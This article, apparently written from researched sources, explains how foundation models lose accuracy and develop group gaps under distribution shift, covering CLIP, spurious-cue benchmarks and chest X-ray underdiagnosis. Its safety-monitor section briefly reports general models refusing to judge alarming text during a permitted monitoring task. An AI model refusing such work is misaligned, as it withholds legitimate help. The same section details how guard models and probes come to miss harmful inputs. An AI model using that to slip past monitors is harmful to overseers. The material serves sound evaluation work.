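# Performance drops and bias of foundation models under distribution shift

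## What distribution shift is and how its effects are measured

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained once on broad data and then reused for many tasks. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it is applied to. Because a foundation model is built for reuse, it will eventually be applied to data from a hospital, language or camera that was rare in its training data. Its accuracy can then fall, and by more for some groups of people than for others.

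*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report from Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model". Its examples were the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image model CLIP. Developers first pretrain such a model on a task whose answers are already in the data. BERT, for example, learned to guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Practicing this on a vast amount of text gives the model a useful internal description of language, which is what developers want from pretraining. The model describes each input with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and inputs with similar content tend to get similar embeddings.

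Developers then adapt the model to a task. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples and usually changes the whole model. Training only a small classifier on the frozen model's embeddings takes less compute. Zero-shot use needs no examples. The user describes the task in words or, with CLIP, writes a caption for each possible answer and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. With all three methods, the adapted model inherits the original model's defects.

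A foundation model's "training data" can mean its pretraining data or the labelled examples used to adapt it to a task. In one of the Stanford report's examples, a model pretrains on satellite images from across the world, learns to predict poverty from labelled examples in Nigeria, and must then predict poverty in Malawi. The model saw images of Malawi during pretraining but had no labelled examples from there.

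### Kinds of shift

Under distribution shift, the joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y differs between the training data and the data the model is used on. Types of shift are distinguished by which part of this distribution changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the distribution of correct labels given an input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a hospital's new scanner might produce lung images with a different contrast, but the correct diagnosis for each patient would not change. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient demographics as typical causes.

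Label shift, known as prevalence shift in medical papers, is a change in how common each class is, p(y), while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, a model trained in a specialist clinic where a third of patients are ill might be used in a screening programme where one in a hundred is. Sick patients look the same as before, so the model misses the same share of them, but a smaller share of its alarms are correct.

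Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups in the data. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the training data as a weighted mixture of groups, Σ α_g P_g, and the deployment data as the same groups with different weights, Σ β_g P_g. For example, an X-ray model may be trained mostly on older patients but used mostly on young ones. A group's training weight can also be zero, in which case the model is used on a group it was never trained on.

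The same framework covers spurious cues, which are features that correlate with the right answer in training but don't determine it. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) repeats the standard example of a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most cows in the training images stand on grass and most camels on sand. Such a classifier labels a cow on sand as a camel. In the mixture formula, the groups are the four combinations of animal and background, and a combination that was rare in training becomes common after the shift.

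Last, the meaning of the label can change, which changes p(y | x). For example, if doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis, a scan that counted as healthy last year may count as diseased now. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this concept shift and ranks it as the most severe form of distribution shift. Facts go out of date in the same way. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model trained before 2023 that still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain, although he has moved to Inter Miami.

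Real shifts seldom involve only one kind of change. Moving a model to a new hospital tends to change the scanners, the patients and the rate of disease at once.

### Safety monitors

A safety monitor is a system that watches the inputs, outputs or internal state of another system and raises an alarm when it detects danger. Most monitors give each case a score and raise the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Three forms are common for language models.

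A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, usually against a fixed list of risk categories. Llama Guard is a well-known example, and the benchmark *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a diagnostic technique for finding out what information a frozen model holds and in which layer. They need little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations they read. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes use about a millionth of the computation that a medium-sized language model would need as the monitor.

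The third form is a general model prompted to judge the text, which is another case of zero-shot use. McKenzie and colleagues found that general models often refused when given alarming text. They got around this by supplying two continuations, one calling the text high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes, and measuring which one the model assigned the higher probability.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of safety questions in Chinese, notes that guard models can misjudge a reply that mixes a refusal with unsafe help, and that prompted judges are sensitive to how the prompt is worded. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, measured that sensitivity in seven models that take images and text. They worded the same safety question in 15 ways and recorded the probability of "unsafe" each time.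 For a typical input, the standard deviation of that probability across the wordings was between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and the benchmark. Editing a monitor's prompt may therefore shift its scores even when the traffic has not changed.

### Error rates and gaps

Let s be the score and t the threshold. Five quantities do most of the work in the studies of shift:

- Miss rate = P(s ≤ t | harmful), the harmful cases without an alarm divided by all harmful cases.
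- False-alarm rate = P(s > t | harmless), the harmless cases with an alarm divided by all harmless cases.
- AUC = P(s of a random harmful case > s of a random harmless case), with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
- Worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over groups g, of P(correct | g).
- Group gap = the error rate in one group minus the same error rate in another.

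In medical tasks, the positive class is "diseased" instead of "harmful", and the formulas stay the same. AUC does not depend on the threshold t. Worst-group accuracy is useful because average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group. For example, one of the chest X-ray collections in *Change is Hard* has 338,134 training images, and its smallest group has 574. A model could get all 574 wrong and lose less than 0.2 percentage points of average accuracy on that collection.

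People often confuse three findings that need different evidence. A drop in average accuracy is the difference between one model's accuracy on two sets of data. A group gap is the difference in a model's performance between two groups within one set of data. Showing that a shift widened a group gap requires comparing the gap before and after the shift, which takes four measurements because both groups must be measured each time.

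Suppose a model errs on 5% of group A and 20% of group B. If A makes up nine tenths of the cases, the average error is 6.5%. If the groups become equally large, it is 12.5%. Average accuracy has dropped by six points, but the error rate in each group, and therefore the 15-point gap between them, has not changed. A gap can also exist without any shift over time or place. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) treats the differences between groups as small shifts. The groups may differ in their inputs, in how common the condition is, or in how it appears. A study that finds a gap at a new hospital cannot show that the move caused it without figures from the old one.

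### A threshold that never moves

A made-up example shows how these quantities can differ. A monitor's scores for harmless cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and its scores for harmful cases follow N(2,1). The operator will accept 5% false alarms and sets the threshold at 1.645, which 5% of harmless cases exceed. The monitor misses harmful cases that score below 1.645, so its miss rate is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below 1.645 − 2 = −0.355, or about 36%.

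| Situation | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | False alarms | Misses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 0 | 2 | 5% | 36% | 0.92 |
| Harmful cases look milder | 0 | 1 | 5% | 74% | 0.76 |
| One group's harmless cases look worse | 0.5 | 2 | 13% | 36% | 0.86 |
| All scores fall by 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.4% | 74% | 0.92 |

In the second row, a shift has made harmful inputs less like those in the calibration data, and the monitor now misses about three in four of them. The false-alarm rate is still 5%, so an operator who watches only complaints about false alarms would not notice the change. Lowering the threshold to 0.645 would bring the miss rate back to 36%, but would also cause false alarms on 26% of harmless cases.

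The third row shows a gap between groups. Harmless messages from one group score half a point higher than everyone else's, perhaps because of a dialect. With the same unchanged threshold for everyone, about 13% of that group's harmless messages trigger false alarms, compared with 5% for others.

AUC does not detect the problem in the last row. Misses have doubled, but every score has fallen by the same amount, so the ranking of cases is unchanged and AUC stays at 0.92. A new threshold would restore the original error rates, if the operator knew that one was needed.

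A shift that moves both groups' scores by the same amount can also widen the gap between their false alarm rates. If the harmless scores of both groups in the third row rise by 0.5, the majority's false alarm rate goes from 5% to 13% and the other group's from 13% to 26%, so the gap grows from about 8 points to about 13. The gap grows because the other group started nearer the threshold and had more of its harmless cases just below it.

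Weng and colleagues chose thresholds that gave 5% false alarms on the training part of UnsafeBench, a set of safe and unsafe images. Averaged over seven models, the false alarm rate was 5.4 to 6.0% on fresh images from the same benchmark and 16.2 to 17.4% on a second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, depending on how they chose the prompt. Detection of unsafe inputs also rose on the second benchmark, from 29.7% to 40.7% for one scoring method, as one expects when scores drift upwards past a fixed threshold. Recalibrating the scores on the first benchmark did not help, and false alarms on the second were still 17.4 and 19.5%. The task changed somewhat along with the data, because the second benchmark pairs each image with a question and the first has images alone.

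False alarms can also fall under distribution shift. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect people using a language model for hacking, and set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On held-out conversations of the same kinds, it flagged 5.44% of the harmless ones and caught 93.1% of the harmful passages. On ordinary coding sessions from elsewhere, it flagged only 0.56%. On isolated one-off requests, it flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones and caught 78.7% of the harmful ones. The units differ (passages, sessions, single requests), so the difference between 93.1% and 78.7% does not cleanly measure a decline in detection. The ranking of monitors also changed. Kimi K3, a prompted general model, caught only 72.7% of the harmful passages in the long conversations, compared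 with the probe's 93.1%, but on isolated requests it and two other prompted models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

A monitor with many harmless users has to operate at a low false-alarm rate, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee good detection there. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues chose as their best had a mean AUC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with 1% false alarms allowed, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Similarly, the made-up monitor has an AUC of 0.92 but catches about 37% when its threshold is set for 1% false alarms.

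### What the Stanford report expected in 2021

Bommasani and colleagues were hopeful that foundation models could improve accuracy under distribution shift. Their main example was CLIP. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP and an older kind of network called ResNet50 both scored 76%. CLIP's accuracy was 6% higher than ResNet50's on a newly collected version of ImageNet and 35% higher on a version made of sketches. Most earlier remedies had made little difference on such tests. Bommasani and colleagues also cited experiments in which a frozen model with a newly trained classifier on top performed better under shift than a fully fine-tuned one. One explanation was that fine-tuning distorts the features learned in pretraining.

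They expected spurious cues and change over time to remain problems. A model will pick up a spurious cue that runs through its pretraining data, and making the model larger does not by itself remove the cue. More varied data might help if the cue holds in only part of the data, because the rest supplies counterexamples. A model also cannot know what happened after its training ended. They also pointed to existing limits on the gains: CLIP did badly zero-shot on satellite images, and pretraining on ImageNet did little for large models on medical scans.

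Safety testing has been slow to address distribution shift. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test for risks defined in advance, such as fixed jailbreak prompts. Only five deal with failures that machine-learning research had documented but safety testing had mostly overlooked, a category that includes distribution shift and unequal harm to vulnerable groups.

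Robustness results are also more ambiguous for foundation models than for most older models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. CLIP learned from internet images and captions, and drawings are common online, so the sketches that were new to the ResNet50 may have been familiar to CLIP.

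## Image classifiers: unfamiliar styles and misleading backgrounds

CLIP's lead over the ResNet50 on sketches may come from sketches in its training data. To test this, researchers had to control which images went into that data and retrain CLIP from scratch.

### How CLIP matches images to captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns images into embeddings and another that turns text into embeddings of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the web, using a method called contrastive training. Each training step computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption in a large batch. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The step then adjusts both networks so that each image's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and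 further from those of the other captions in the batch.

For zero-shot use, let t_c be the caption for class c, such as "a photo of a dog", φ_I the image network and φ_T the text network. CLIP's choice for an image x is then:

predicted class = argmax_c cos(φ_I(x), φ_T(t_c))

This procedure doesn't mark which part of a picture is the object. If most pictures with "duck" in the caption also show a pond, the pond helps match picture to caption, so training strengthens the word's association with the pond as well as with the duck.

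CLIP did well on sketches and also on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions on which networks trained on ImageNet had done poorly. Many researchers took this as evidence that it could handle styles absent from its training data. In 2022 Alex Fang and coworkers found that its success depended on which images were in the training data. Captions, contrastive training and the number of images made little difference. The training data might have included the test images or near copies of them, so in 2023 a team led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan deleted from a public web collection the images that closely resembled test images. CLIP trained on the rest still did well.

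That check had a hole in it. Deleting copies of the test sketches leaves millions of other sketches in place.

### CLIP trained only on photographs

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, solved this problem by removing the entire style from the training images. OpenAI's training images are not public, so they used LAION-400M, an open set of 400 million captioned web images, and cut it to 200 million by dropping near-duplicates.

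They labelled 19,000 random images from this collection by hand, plus 12,000 from the standard test sets. Images that preserved fine texture, such as photographs and very realistic computer renderings, counted as natural. Those with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, counted as renditions. They labelled collages, pictures of text and other mixed cases as ambiguous. They trained CLIP-based style classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled web images and kept the other 6,000 for choosing and testing the classifiers.

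For this purpose, keeping a sketch by mistake is much worse than discarding a good photograph, so the team set the thresholds high enough that 98% of the validation images each classifier accepted had the right style. At that setting, the photograph classifier found only 41% of the photographs. But the filter started with 200 million images, so it still left about 57 million photographs (the dataset LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition).

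According to the classifiers, at least 7.9% of the 200 million web images in the CLIP-style training data were renditions, or 13.9% at looser thresholds, compared with 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training images. In the 2023 dataset without near copies of the test images, at least 6.4% were still renditions.

Many supposedly pure test sets turned out to mix styles too, so the team filtered those as well. They then trained a small version of CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other training sets of the same size. These are its average accuracies on the cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions:

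| Training set, 57 million images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Adding renditions to the training data more than doubles accuracy on renditions and hardly changes accuracy on photographs. The drop looks smaller on the original test sets (22.0% against 40.7% for the random sample), presumably because some of the "renditions" there are photographs. The filter's precision for photographs was 95% on held-out web images, so LAION-Natural probably still contains some drawings. Those would help the photograph-only model, so the true drop is, if anything, larger.

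These models trained on a seventh as many images as OpenAI's full-size CLIP, so applying the result to that model is an extrapolation. The evidence for it is that the gap did not shrink as the training sets grew from 4 million images to 57 million. On most rendition tests, the photograph-only model stayed at about 0.4 times the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random sample.

Photographs do teach a model something about drawings. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to fixed sets of photographs, the models with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But a few renditions did more good than a much larger number of extra photographs. (The paper contradicts itself on the best mixture, which its text puts at one to three photographs per rendition and a figure caption at one to three renditions per photograph.)

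### Whether other styles can stand in for a missing one

The photograph-only experiment took away every other style at once, which is harsher than most real situations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues took away one style at a time in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They started from captioned photographs and added pictures from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes of object as clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. The training sets were of comparable size, and the test was always the same. For sketches, it used sketches of a fixed subset of the classes:

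| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles | 30.1% |
| Photographs and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs, four other styles, sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| All of these plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

CLIP can generalize to a style it has never seen if it has seen enough other styles. Training on the four other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points, which closed a little under half of the gap to the model trained on sketches of the tested classes.

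Adding sketches of other classes slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to use drawing style as a spurious cue. If the training data contain sketches of cats but none of dogs, the model learns to treat being a sketch as evidence for "cat" and calls sketched dogs cats. To test this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose to 27.1% without the other styles and 36.9% with them, as this explanation predicts.

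A model trained on all the styles recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes whose doodles were in its training data, but only 1.7% of doodles from the other classes. Kempf and colleagues found that the network shared fewer neurons between doodles and the other styles than among those other styles. That would explain the gap, because a model that processes doodles separately can't use what it learned about dogs from photographs to recognise doodles of dogs. However, this is a correlation observed in one style, and all the models in the study were small and trained on about 0.5 to 10 million images.

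Later work has mostly accepted that coverage explains much of CLIP's robustness. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tries to fix the resulting testing problem by making CLIP forget certain styles before testing it on them. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a paper on a dataset of 3.1 million industrial images, describes CLIP as covering so much that most real-world images are effectively in distribution. But high-resolution industrial images are rare on the web, and the paper concludes from its tests that CLIP can't serve as a universal detector of unfamiliar inputs.

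### LAION-C: distortions the web does not contain

Damaged images raise the same problem as drawings. The standard test, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression to ImageNet photographs, but the web is full of blurry, noisy and badly compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found examples in LAION by searching for the names of the distortions. They built a replacement for ImageNet-C from six distortions so artificial that hardly any web image has them.

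The benchmark uses ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes such as "dog", "boat" and "chair", with 273 photographs per class. Each photograph appears with each of the six distortions at five intensities, which makes more than 130,000 images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on all of these images, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of 48,000.

They also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory booth. Each student saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each did 600 trials, 11,400 in total, and could earn a cash bonus for high accuracy. Each student worked on only two of the distortions, so only about six people saw each distortion.

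The table gives accuracies averaged over the five intensities. Guessing would give about 6%. "Best model" means the best of the 18 models for which the paper lists detailed scores.

| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short coloured strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
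| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes brightness in a grid pattern | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

A large model pretrained with CLIP and then fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs but 57.3% on LAION-C's distorted images, which cover the same 16 classes. GPT-4o scored 54.1% on LAION-C, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and an older ResNet-50 19.9%. On ImageNet-C, the average model stayed near or above 60% even at high distortion intensities.

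The low scores are partly by design, because Li and colleagues set the highest intensity of each distortion at the point where either people or a mid-sized vision model could only guess. Comparing models with people is more informative, and the best models do well. The top model, EVA-G, averaged 67.5%, while the best human score on each distortion averaged 55.2% and the average person scored 47.0%. Only a few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on similar tests. Nearly all of the models' lead comes from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. On the other three distortions, the best people and the best models score about the same.

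How the models do this is harder to explain. One hypothesis in the paper is that pretraining helped. EVA models learn partly by filling in hidden patches of images, which could help them recognize objects despite the stickers. If so, their training included something similar to the test. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because BEiT-v2 also learned from images with hidden patches, and it scored 43.8% on stickers and only 11.8% on shapes.

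Models also make different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the proportion of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the proportion expected by chance. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that their results overlap no more than expected by chance. The values ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, so a model that still gets the answer right is probably using the little background that remains.

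Models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have been tested on somewhat different benchmarks. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models and people can name a picture that emerges only when they combine many local cues. It requires a free answer, whereas LAION-C offers a choice among 16 classes. On one set of 60 items, GPT-5.5 got 18% right, GLM-5V-Turbo 28% and Qwen3.7-Plus 30%, while two people averaged 67%. Results varied widely between types of item. On one type, the best model scored 88% and the average person 71%, but on another the best model scored 18% and the average person 89%. Whether models or people do better still seems to depend mostly on the kind of image the tester chooses.

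### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds, a benchmark from 2019, tests how classifiers that rely on the background, which works when the background is typical, do when it is unusual. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto other backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 1,057 waterbirds over water and 56 over land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from other colours, and sex is the spurious cue. The training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. As with the cows and camels, each benchmark has four groups. Some spurious cues are much harder to see than a lake, such as the trace that a hospital leaves in its tissue images.

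*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) tested 11 foundation models on nine group robustness benchmarks. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network classified 92.2% of Waterbirds images correctly zero-shot, but only 36.6% in the worst group, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes. On CelebA the gap was much smaller, with 81.9% on average and 74.0% in the worst group. The largest gap was on a benchmark that tests variation within a class rather than backgrounds. One class covers several kinds of animal (gibbons and gorillas are both "ape"), and the same model averaged 86.7% but got 6.0% in the worst group.

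Zero-shot CLIP never trained on the lopsided training sets, so the association behind these results must come from pretraining. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) analysed how it could arise in a simplified mathematical model of contrastive training. If waterbirds and water usually occur together in the pretraining images and captions, the text network learns almost the same embedding for descriptions of the bird and of the background. The image network learns features that mix the two and give the background more weight. Setlur and colleagues proved that in this setting, zero-shot accuracy is below chance on images where bird and background don't match, even with infinitely many pretraining images of the same kind.

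Their measurements on real models broadly agree with the theorem. A larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, identified the background correctly at least 90.6% of the time in every Waterbirds group, but it identified only 59.4% of the birds in the worst group. That is still above chance, so the theorem overstates the problem for this model. It is also far above the 25.7% that Zhang and Ré measured for ViT-L/14. The two teams may have used different captions or differently trained versions of the model. Whatever the reason, the gap suggests that a single worst-group score for CLIP on Waterbirds is not very reliable.

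Setlur and colleagues concluded that simply telling the model to ignore the cue does not help, but their results are mixed. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 77.7% to 86.7% on CelebA, but fell from 59.3% to 52.8% on a benchmark of toxic comments, which they ran with a language model. They describe the CelebA task the other way round, with hair colour as the cue and sex as the answer.

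### Larger models and more data

Setlur and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the same family. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or grew as models and pretraining datasets got larger. But when the researchers trained a new classifier on the models' embeddings, using labels for every group, larger models did better on the worst group. Their embeddings therefore contained more of the information needed to classify that group, which zero-shot classification failed to use.

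A much larger comparison now exists. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models of the CLIP type, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Besides ImageNet and CelebA they used UrbanCars, which has two spurious cues at once. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the scenery and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may point the wrong way. They computed rank correlations, where 1 means that the models' order on one measure matches their order on the other exactly:

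| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Correlations like these don't isolate the effect of model size, because larger models often have better training data too. Sarridis and colleagues therefore made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image network differed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by 0.6 points on average. On UrbanCars it fell by 4.2 points on average, but the results varied widely, with rises in 12 comparisons and falls in 13. Using a larger model is therefore not a reliable way to improve worst-group accuracy, though it would be too strong to say that larger models are worse here.

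The new results on training data are more hopeful than those of 2024. Models trained on more images did better in the worst group on both benchmarks, and careful image selection also seemed to help. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a heavily filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% in the worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on an unfiltered web crawl of similar size averaged 54.1%. The paper attributes this difference to "curation alone", which is hard to accept because the two sets of models also differ in design.

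The most useful finding for anyone choosing a model may be that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the worst group. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% in the worst UrbanCars group. The study excluded proprietary models and models with more than 3.6 billion parameters.

### Training a small classifier on top

If the embeddings contain the right information, training a small model on top of them may be enough. Zhang and Ré found that the obvious way of doing this can make performance worse. They froze CLIP and trained either a linear classifier on its embeddings or an adapter, a two-layer network that transforms an image's embedding before CLIP compares it with the captions. They trained both on ordinary labelled data, in which the cue usually matches the correct label, so relying on the cue reduced training error.

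Their remedy, the contrastive adapter, changes which examples the adapter learns from. It starts with an image that CLIP misclassifies zero-shot, which is likely to be one where the cue misleads. The training pulls the embedding u of this image towards the embeddings p of images from the same class that CLIP gets right. It also pushes u away from the embeddings m of the most similar images in other classes. With P images to pull towards, and with all embeddings scaled to length 1, the loss is

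loss(u) = −(1/P) Σ_p log [ exp(u·p/τ) / ( exp(u·p/τ) + Σ_m exp(u·m/τ) ) ]

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is small when u is much closer to its own class than to its neighbours from other classes. So a waterbird over land has to end up near the waterbirds over water. A second loss term keeps every image close to the caption of its class.

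The results for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, given as average / worst-group accuracy, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 92.2% / 36.6% | 81.9% / 74.0% |
| Linear classifier | 93.5% / 7.9% | 94.7% / 11.9% |
| Ordinary adapter | 96.0% / 60.8% | 94.2% / 36.1% |
| Contrastive adapter | 89.4% / 83.7% | 90.7% / 90.0% |

The linear classifier improved average accuracy over zero-shot CLIP on both benchmarks, but it misclassified about nine in ten images in the worst group. Anyone comparing only the averages would have missed this failure and preferred the linear classifier. The contrastive adapter's average accuracy was a few points lower than the ordinary adapter's, but it nearly closed the accuracy gap between groups. It has about 263,000 parameters, roughly 1% of the number that earlier methods trained to get similar results.

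The method does not always work best. On the ape benchmark, where the groups were about the same size, the ordinary adapter did better in the worst group (70.7% against 62.0%). The method also needs labelled images, including at least a few where the cue is misleading. Training requires no group labels, but Zhang and Ré used them on the validation data to choose settings, so someone must already know what the cue is.

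Newer methods try to do without that knowledge. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the reason why a linear classifier likes some features more than others. Standard training adds a penalty τ‖w‖² on the size of the classifier's weights w, where τ now sets the strength of the penalty. Let λ_k be the variance of the embeddings along direction k, and let v_k be how heavily the classifier relies on that direction once every direction has been put on the same scale. The penalty then equals

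τ Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

which makes high-variance directions cheap to use. If the background varies 25 times as much as the shape of the bird, relying on the background costs a twenty-fifth as much. Whitening rescales the embeddings, and removes the correlations between directions, so that every λ_k is 1 and the discount disappears.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without group labels. The main image tests used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the benchmark, so the size of the gain may differ for CLIP. The method works only if the spurious cue is a high-variance feature. On MultiNLI, a language benchmark where words like "never" are the misleading cue, whitening made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be "simple" in this sense, and that a classifier may need it to judge how two sentences relate.

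## Chest X-ray models: missed disease by sex, age and race

In medical images, a spurious cue can be a characteristic of the patient. For example, if most healthy patients in a training set are young, signs of youth in an X-ray help a model predict that a patient is healthy, but it may then overlook disease in young people. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term underdiagnosis for wrongly labelling a sick patient as healthy, an error that may leave the patient untreated.

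Chest X-ray models can underdiagnose in two ways. Most predict a separate label for each disease, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and can miss a disease that is present. Many also predict a "no finding" label, which means that the X-ray shows nothing wrong. A false positive on this label means the model has labelled a sick patient healthy.

### An audit of a proprietary model

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed audit of an X-ray foundation model for gaps between patient groups. Andrew Sellergren and coworkers at Google released the model in 2022. They trained it first on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 from India and the rest from the United States. The X-ray stage used contrastive training to separate normal from abnormal images. The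 model is proprietary, so outsiders can send it an image and receive an embedding but can't change the model itself.

Glocker and colleagues therefore trained three small classifiers on the frozen embeddings. They compared these with DenseNet-121, an ordinary network pretrained on photographs and then trained in full on X-rays. The data were 127,118 X-rays of 42,884 patients from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. They used 76,205 of the X-rays for training, 12,673 for choosing settings and 38,240 for testing.

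About 78% of the test images show White patients, 15% Asian patients and 7% Black patients, and the Black patients are about seven years younger on average than the White ones. Error rates could therefore differ between groups even if the model treated similar patients alike. To correct for this, the team resampled the test set, drawing images at random until the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and rates of disease. Each image could be drawn more than once, so the 2,746 images of Black patients count for as much as the 29,844 images of White patients. Resampling can't make up for there being only 879 Black patients.

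For each label, the team set one threshold for everyone that gave a 20% false-alarm rate across all patients. They then summarized each group's results with Youden's J:

J = (1 − miss rate) − false-alarm rate

J is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. A model that detects 77% of effusions and raises false alarms on 20% of images without one has a J of 0.57.

Before measuring errors, the researchers looked for group differences in the embeddings. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which embeddings vary most. The first three directions mainly separated sick patients from healthy ones. Along each direction, the researchers compared men with women and each pair of racial groups, for 12 comparisons in total. Ten of the differences were statistically significant in the foundation model and four in the ordinary network. A statistically significant difference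 may still be too small to affect a diagnosis.

All three classifiers did worse overall than the ordinary network, and much worse on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). On "no finding", J for women was 6.8 to 7.8% below the average across groups, depending on the classifier. On pleural effusion, J for Black patients was 10.7 to 11.6% below that average. These percentages are relative, so an 11% shortfall from an average J of 0.50 gives a J of about 0.445.

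The ordinary network had gaps too. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) had already tested the same network on balanced data in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They found that its J was about 3% below average for women on "no finding" and about 5% below average for Black patients on pleural effusion. The foundation model's gaps were roughly twice as large.

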